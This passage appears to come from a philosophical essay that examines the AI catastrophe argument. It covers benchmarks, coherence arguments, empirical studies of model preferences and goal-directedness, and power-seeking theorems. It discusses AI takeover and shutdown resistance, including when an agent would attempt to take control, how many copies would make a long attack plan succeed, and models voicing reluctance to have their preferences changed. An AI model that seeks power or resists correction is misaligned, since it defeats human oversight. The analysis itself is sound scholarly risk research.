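Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Human participants scored about 0.90 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version that showed the boxes only as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a written description that contained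 no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easier version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Newer models may do much better with images, but these results still show that a good average score can be a poor predictor of performance on a task that people find simple. In a conflict, people could exploit a weakness like this, but only until developers or the system itself repaired it.

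A strong general factor does not show that one mechanism produces all the scores. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical regularity from a cause, following a long debate about human intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate merely because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With five such tests, a single component will explain about (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 of the variation, which is 68%. That is close to the results for language models, even though there is no general ability in this example.

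Abilities may also support each other's growth, as reading helps a child learn history. Further explanations for language models are that they learn from similar text and that their developers work to improve their scores on popular benchmarks. In earlier work, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models, but thought it reflected achievement rather than intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy between models and people who take tests as mathematical rather than cognitive.

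Why the scores rise together matters because the risk argument is about systems and tasks that nobody has tested yet. If one mechanism underlies all the scores, improving it should also improve abilities that no benchmark covers. But if they rise together because developers train models on everything at once, a change in training could raise some without the others. Krakauer's five core benchmarks all have answers that are easy to check, and none tests persuasion or planning against a determined opponent. A model could improve on them without becoming equally good at outwitting people.

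### Two scores for one model

A benchmark score also doesn't show which system has the ability. Giving a model a test with many steps requires a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, what it can look back at and how it acts. For example, such a test might require a player to work out how unfamiliar environments function.

Suppose a model scores 60% with the harness that the testers use for every model, and almost 100% with a harness that the model's developer designed to help it keep track of what it has seen.

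It makes sense to use the same harness when comparing models under equal conditions. But the lower score still depends on a harness, so each score measures a model together with software rather than the model alone. This is a small example of Vinding's point that much of the ability to achieve a goal may lie in the tools.

For the risk argument, the more relevant score is usually the one from the best available combination of model and harness, because people who deploy a system will want it to work well. A high score from that combination isn't evidence of general ability unless the same harness also helps with very different tasks. It would be stronger evidence if the model had written the harness itself after recognizing what it was missing, because the ability to make suitable tools for a new problem is a better candidate for a general ability to steer outcomes than a high score with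 tools someone else made.

### Doing without a general ability

Chalmers saw in 2010 that some readers would reject the idea of a single thing called intelligence, so he restated his argument without it. The restated argument needs only three assumptions. The first is that increases in some capacity *G* bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with *G*. The second is that people can create systems with more *G* than they have themselves. The third is that a large enough increase in *G* always produces some increase in a capacity *H* that we care about.

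His example of *G* is programming ability, and *H* might be some kind of reasoning. If each generation of systems has 10% more programming ability than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the ability is more than 100 times what it was at the start. If reasoning improves along with it, however slowly, reasoning will eventually go far beyond the human level too.

This makes the assumption about breadth much easier to examine, because we can ask separately about each capacity that matters, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world. Chalmers regards the answers as open. He also weakens the assumption by requiring the connection to hold only for some type of system that people could build, and by allowing *G* to lead to *H* indirectly. For example, a superb programmer with no talent for persuasion might be able to build another system that has it.

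The chain fails at the start if better programmers don't produce proportionately better programmers. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom give too little support for their assumptions about growth. Chalmers himself calls proportionality the most crucial assumption in his argument. Benthall's point about the cost of better data and hardware also applies here. But these doubts concern how fast one capacity can grow, and they would apply even if general intelligence existed.

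Defenders of the risk argument can also drop the assumption of explosive growth and argue that a few dangerous abilities may be enough. A machine doesn't need to understand poetry or fold laundry to defeat people. Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability already requires superiority only at some set of tasks that bring power. The machine designer with 24 bits in one domain may be a better model of such a machine than the all-rounder.

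This reply makes it easier to accept the premise that people can build such systems, since specialized ability has often come before general ability, but it makes the argument depend more on the premise about control. A system that could only break into computers might do enormous damage, but people could respond in ways that didn't involve computers, such as cutting its power supply. The system would have to foresee those responses and be able to deal with them. The set of abilities therefore has to include whatever the system would need to make up for its weaknesses, such as the ability to hire people, build tools or learn quickly.

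A short list of that kind is still much less than general ability. It also weakens Müller and Cannon's suggestion that a machine broad enough to be dangerous would reconsider its goals, because we have less reason to expect a narrower machine to do so. But "optimization power" can then no longer stand for X without further explanation. Anyone who uses the term has to name the abilities they mean and give evidence that one system, or a group of systems working together, could have enough of each at the same time.

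## Whether steering outcomes requires coherent goals

Even a system with every dangerous ability on such a list could steer outcomes only if it directed those abilities toward something. Critics think the new vocabulary takes this for granted. They say that calling a machine a powerful optimizer already assumes it has a stable preference ordering, and that a machine with one is close to being the single-minded agent of the paperclip story.

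Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power requires an ordering, and he acknowledges that some processes don't have one. In evolution, gene variant A may displace B, B may displace C, and C may displace A. A population could cycle through these variants forever. No ranking puts each variant above the one it displaces, so Yudkowsky concludes that we can't interpret the population as optimizing while it cycles, unless the process places a high value on the stages it passes through.

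An agent can cycle through choices without having circular preferences. One reader of Yudkowsky's account imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner chooses something different each time, because food is worth less to him just after a meal. Another reader suggested testing whether the cycle leaves the agent worse off than staying still would have. If it does, the agent's preferences may really be circular.

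### The money pump

Suppose someone prefers a flat in Athens to one in Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens, and would pay $1,000 for any move to a flat they prefer. They start in Cairo and pay to move to Berlin, then to Athens, then back to Cairo. They end up in the same flat with $3,000 less. A dealer who took them through this cycle ten times would collect $30,000. Philosophers call this a money pump.

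Money pumps belong to a family of coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a rational agent will maximize expected utility. According to the AI researcher Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, their shared claim is that an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. In Katja Grace's (2021) summary, the arguments imply that whatever you care about, you are best off giving it consistent numerical values and maximizing their expected sum.

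We can use advice to predict what machines will do only if we have reason to think they will follow it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney reports Yudkowsky's reason, which is that optimization processes such as training will penalize sure losses and so eliminate the agents that suffer them. If so, we should expect any system that people have optimized enough to be coherent, and calling it an optimizer requires no further assumption.

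This pressure is real but uneven. The owner of the flat loses money only if somebody offers the right trades in the right order. A system could have circular preferences about matters that never come up in its training, and nothing would correct them. Coherence should therefore develop first where mistakes are frequent and have serious consequences.

### What a utility function rules out

Shah objects that the conclusion of a coherence argument is too weak to matter, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace, who rejects his overall conclusion, gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximizes utility, yet nobody would say it has goals.

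The trick resembles saying that a rock prefers the place where it stopped, but here it undermines an inference rather than a measurement. Even if we could prove that every advanced AI maximizes a utility function, the function might be like the creature's, so we couldn't conclude that the AI would make plans, acquire resources or care what happened to the world.

A money pump shows that an agent is incoherent only if we assume limits on what the agent cares about. In the example of the flats, the owner looks foolish because we assume that they care only about where they live and how much money they have. If they also enjoy moving house, $3,000 might be a fair price for three moves, and they have lost nothing by their own standard.

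Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Defenders usually make the connection by restricting the utility function. If it can depend only on the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist, it can't reward twitching for its own sake. This makes it much harder to find a function that the twitching creature maximizes, so the claim that a system maximizes one is informative.

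The restriction needs its own justification, and the most plausible one comes from how developers train AI. If they reward a coding agent when a program passes a set of tests, training favours agents that act as if they care about the result. This is a claim about engineering, and it applies to some systems more than others. A system that wanted only to ignore the future and act on impulse would also be coherent, but it would have no use for resources or control, however competently it satisfied that desire.

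### Preferences with gaps

Other critics think the theorems don't even establish that a rational agent must maximize a utility function. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have criticized the claim that an agent must do this to avoid sure losses, and Tarsney shares their scepticism. One difficulty is that an agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them.

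Suppose someone can't decide between working as a nurse and working as a pilot. If they were indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year for nursing would make them choose it, but they may still be undecided with the extra money. They might then swap the better-paid nursing job for the pilot's job, and later swap the pilot's job for a nursing job without the extra $1,000. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up $1,000 a year worse off.

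They can protect themselves by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they have given up the better-paid nursing job, for example, they refuse the ordinary one. No dealer can then exploit them in this way, but no utility function represents their preferences. Such a function would have to give the pilot's job the same number as both nursing jobs, although one nursing job is better than the other.

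A defender could answer that the person now acts as if they preferred flying, so they are becoming coherent. But if the offers had come in a different order, the same person might have ended up committed to nursing. Their behaviour depends on their history, and an observer who assumed one fixed ranking from the start would sometimes predict it wrongly.

The coherence arguments still give us a reason to expect highly optimized systems to waste less. We can't infer from them whether such systems will pursue lasting goals in the world, so we have to look at the systems themselves.

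### Preferences that become more consistent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of language models are coherent. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between two at a time. They presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

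They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The model should prefer *x* to *y* with probability

Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the mean for *x* is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The more choices the formula predicts correctly, the more coherent the preferences are.

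The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, the probability that three outcomes would form a circle was below 1%, compared with 25% if a model had chosen between each pair at random.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. They increasingly valued situations for the outcomes they would probably lead to, as an agent with instrumental goals would. This effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, which suggests the models were responding to how one event leads to another. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

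This is good evidence that the preferences models express are far from random. It is weaker evidence about what models will do, because almost all the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the model. Similarly, a person who consistently ranks honesty above money on questionnaires might still cheat on their taxes.

Mazeika and colleagues also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI. Models moderately favoured gaining power without coercion, and this preference changed little with capability. More capable models tended to disfavour coercive power, with exceptions. Larger models were less willing to accept large changes to their future preferences. That fits Häggström's prediction that agents will want to keep their goals, but an expressed dislike of change doesn't show that a model would resist it.

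### Errors that become less consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models fail. A model might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong thing, or because its behaviour varies unpredictably. To separate these, they divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is correct, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

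The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved performance and, except in Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence.

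The results for model size were mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

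They conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion calls for caution because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even when the variance falls. If a model's bias² and variance are both 50, its incoherence is 50%. If a better model reduces them to 2 and 8, its incoherence is 80%, even though its behaviour is much less variable.

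The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers specify objectives badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Russell and Kovarik are mainly worried about this case, which the experiment doesn't test. A system with some other goal could also give erratic answers to questions that don't affect that goal.

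Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and only a vanishingly small share of dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. But developers don't choose systems at random, just as they don't choose goals at random.

Averaging can remove much of the incoherence. When the researchers combined several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If a single answer has a bias² of 36 and a variance of 64, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 4 and the incoherence from 64% to 10%. Averaging is easy for exam questions but often impossible for actions in the world, because a system can't start over after it has deleted a file or sent a message.

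### Using the abilities a system has

A system might fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal. Their formula is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

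Researchers can estimate what a model could achieve on a task by breaking the task into parts and testing the model on each one. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Suppose that random choices would give a 15-centimetre tower, that the model's skill at measuring blocks should allow it to build one of 17 centimetres, and that it actually builds one of 16.5. Its goal-directedness is 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choices. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

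The measurements contain random errors of about 10% of a block's height, so a model should measure each block several times and average the results. For a block 8 centimetres high, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then measured each only once and built a poor tower.

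Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully so. The length of the text that models had to keep track of didn't explain the shortfall.

The experiment measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, and a model that balanced these aims against building a tall tower would score badly even if its preferences were coherent. The models are also old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The definition is still useful because it separates goal-directedness from capability, which the phrase "powerful optimizer" conflates.

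In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across grids with walls. It chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving up and to the right.

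When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids without a key.

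An agent that heads the wrong way may lack commitment to its goal, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's internal activity, from which they recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look aimless from outside may be reasonable given what the model represents.

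### Why the experiments seem to conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, and Hägele and colleagues found that they are sometimes less so. Both results can be true of the same model, because the first group measured whether a model's stated preferences agree with each other, and the second measured how much of its remaining error is inconsistent. Similarly, a chess player may always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and still lose in a different way every time. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the objective before they learn to pursue it reliably, which would produce this pattern.

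The block and grid experiments instead measure how well a model pursues a goal that somebody has just given it. The risk argument depends on a model keeping one goal of its own through a long task while it acquires resources, meets opposition and changes its plans. None of the four experiments tests this kind of coherence. They do show that coherence comes in degrees and that a capable model can be much more coherent in some respects than in others, so nobody can infer coherence from capability alone.

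### From a coherent goal to the pursuit of power

Even if a system has stable goals, the risk argument still needs the claim that power would help with most goals, so that the system would probably seek it. Tarsney tries to make this claim precise. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and asks what a "random agent" would do, meaning an expected utility maximizer whose goals we know nothing about.

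Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. The first lets it choose outcome A or B, and the second lets it choose A, B or C. There is a one-third chance that C is its favourite, in which case it takes the second door. Otherwise both doors lead to its favourite, and it picks one at random. Overall, it takes the door with more options two thirds of the time.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is always more likely to choose the larger set of options when it includes everything in the smaller one. If the larger set also lets the agent improve on every option in the smaller one, whatever the agent wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even if doing so carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. More money or computing power might have this effect, at least approximately. Survival also fits, since an agent that stays alive can usually choose to do nothing, which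 is all a dead agent can do.

Most real decisions close off some options and open others, and for these decisions Tarsney's results give the risk argument less support. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each. Which path gives the agent more power?

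An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others excellent will take the first path, because it can avoid the terrible one. An agent that finds one outcome excellent and the others worthless will take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of the excellent one instead of about 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will choose in every case, so we have to know something about its goals.

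He thinks the prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Suppose an agent values complete success at 1 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. If it expects only 0.2 from cooperating with people, it will try to take control when its chance of success is above 20%, but if it expects 0.9, it will need a chance above 90%. Few agents would have such a high chance in a world with many strong rivals, and cooperating might look better.

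This makes the premise about power-seeking depend on the premise about control. Great capability can make a takeover likely enough to succeed that a system's existing motives are sufficient, though it doesn't create those motives. If people could reliably stop such systems, many of the systems would have less reason to try.

### Whether the defences are strong enough

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk move too easily between three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue power, and that they would probably pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the argument for catastrophe requires the third claim.

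Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that follows such principles may be perfectly coherent. It cares about several things, and taking over the world would sacrifice too many of them.

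A defender may answer that badly designed AI wouldn't have these scruples. Thorstad agrees that AI systems will probably have somewhat undesirable goals, but he points out that a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would fit that description. Catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it would accept disempowerment to get more of it.

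Thorstad doubts that familiar examples of AI misbehaviour support such a prediction. In one, an agent that learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks a language model is much less likely to do this, since the model can explain why that would be a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

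But a model that can explain a mistake can still make it. Arghal and colleagues' model sometimes went after useless keys in a task it plainly understood. It almost always reached the goal anyway, so this is a small lapse and nothing like the failure Thorstad has in mind. Still, it shows that talking with a model about what it would do gives only weak evidence of how it will act.

Thorstad also examines mathematical theorems about power-seeking, mainly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, who show, roughly, that keeping more options open is best for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and then settle in one of two rooms, and the three final states are worth 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms and different values for all 100 final states, it would be best in 1% of the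 orders.

Thorstad replies that we learn little about what an actual agent wants by counting possible preference orders. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. He could have had the opposite preferences, but he was never at serious risk of having them. Listing a hundred more crimes would add many more orders that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, how likely an AI is to resist shutdown depends on its training, which the theorems don't describe.

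He supports this with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with 200 connected states. The agent harmlessly counts sheep there and can never leave. Dreamland now has more final states than the 99 rooms, so most preference orders favour going there. If we trust the counting, we have found an easy way to make AI harmless. But if we think a sensible agent would treat all 200 states as the same, we have admitted that the number of states doesn't predict its choice.

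This is a serious objection to using the theorems as forecasts, and it also applies to Tarsney's random agent if we take that agent to represent the AI that companies will build. Tarsney doesn't take it that way, and he says that the final goals of actual systems might make them averse to seeking power or make their power harmless. His results show that power is useful in a precise sense, which Thorstad can accept.

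Thorstad shows that the leading arguments fail to establish that power-seeking on a catastrophic scale is likely, but he doesn't show that it is unlikely. The conclusion of the schematic argument is only that building very capable systems risks catastrophe, and one system with the wrong goals might be enough to cause it if nobody could stop that system. To estimate the risk, though, we would need evidence about the goals that training produces, and the usefulness of power isn't evidence of what those goals are.

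### Harm without full coherence

Defenders of the risk argument can concede that advanced AI may never have one stable goal and reply that a partly coherent system could still do enormous harm. Humans already steer the future without being fully coherent. Their preferences are inconsistent and change over time, yet they have fought world wars and driven other species to extinction.

A system also needs to keep a goal only for as long as its plan takes. Suppose it has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step. It would complete a 32-step attack on a computer network about 72% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. If 23,000 copies each tried the longer plan independently, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. In practice, copies might interfere with each other or all go wrong at the same point, and people would notice many of the failures.

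Some harm requires no lasting goal. If a system controls a power grid or a weapon, one erratic decision could kill many people. Hägele and colleagues expect accidents of this kind.

This reply defends the premise that people could not control such systems if the systems opposed them, but only for brief opposition. A system that pursued a bad plan for one day might be impossible to stop that day. The premise is harder to defend over months or years, because a system that kept changing its aims would undo some of its own work and give people time to recover.

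Anyone who makes this reply gives up the premise that, for most final goals, high X leads a system to pursue resources and control. That premise assumes an agent that ranks futures in a stable way and works out that power would help it reach the better ones. Tarsney's agents, for example, are certain that their utilities will never change. A partly coherent system may still seek power, perhaps because its training rewarded it for doing so or because power served a temporary goal. But a defender would have to show this for the particular kind of system and could no longer derive it from the system's optimization power.
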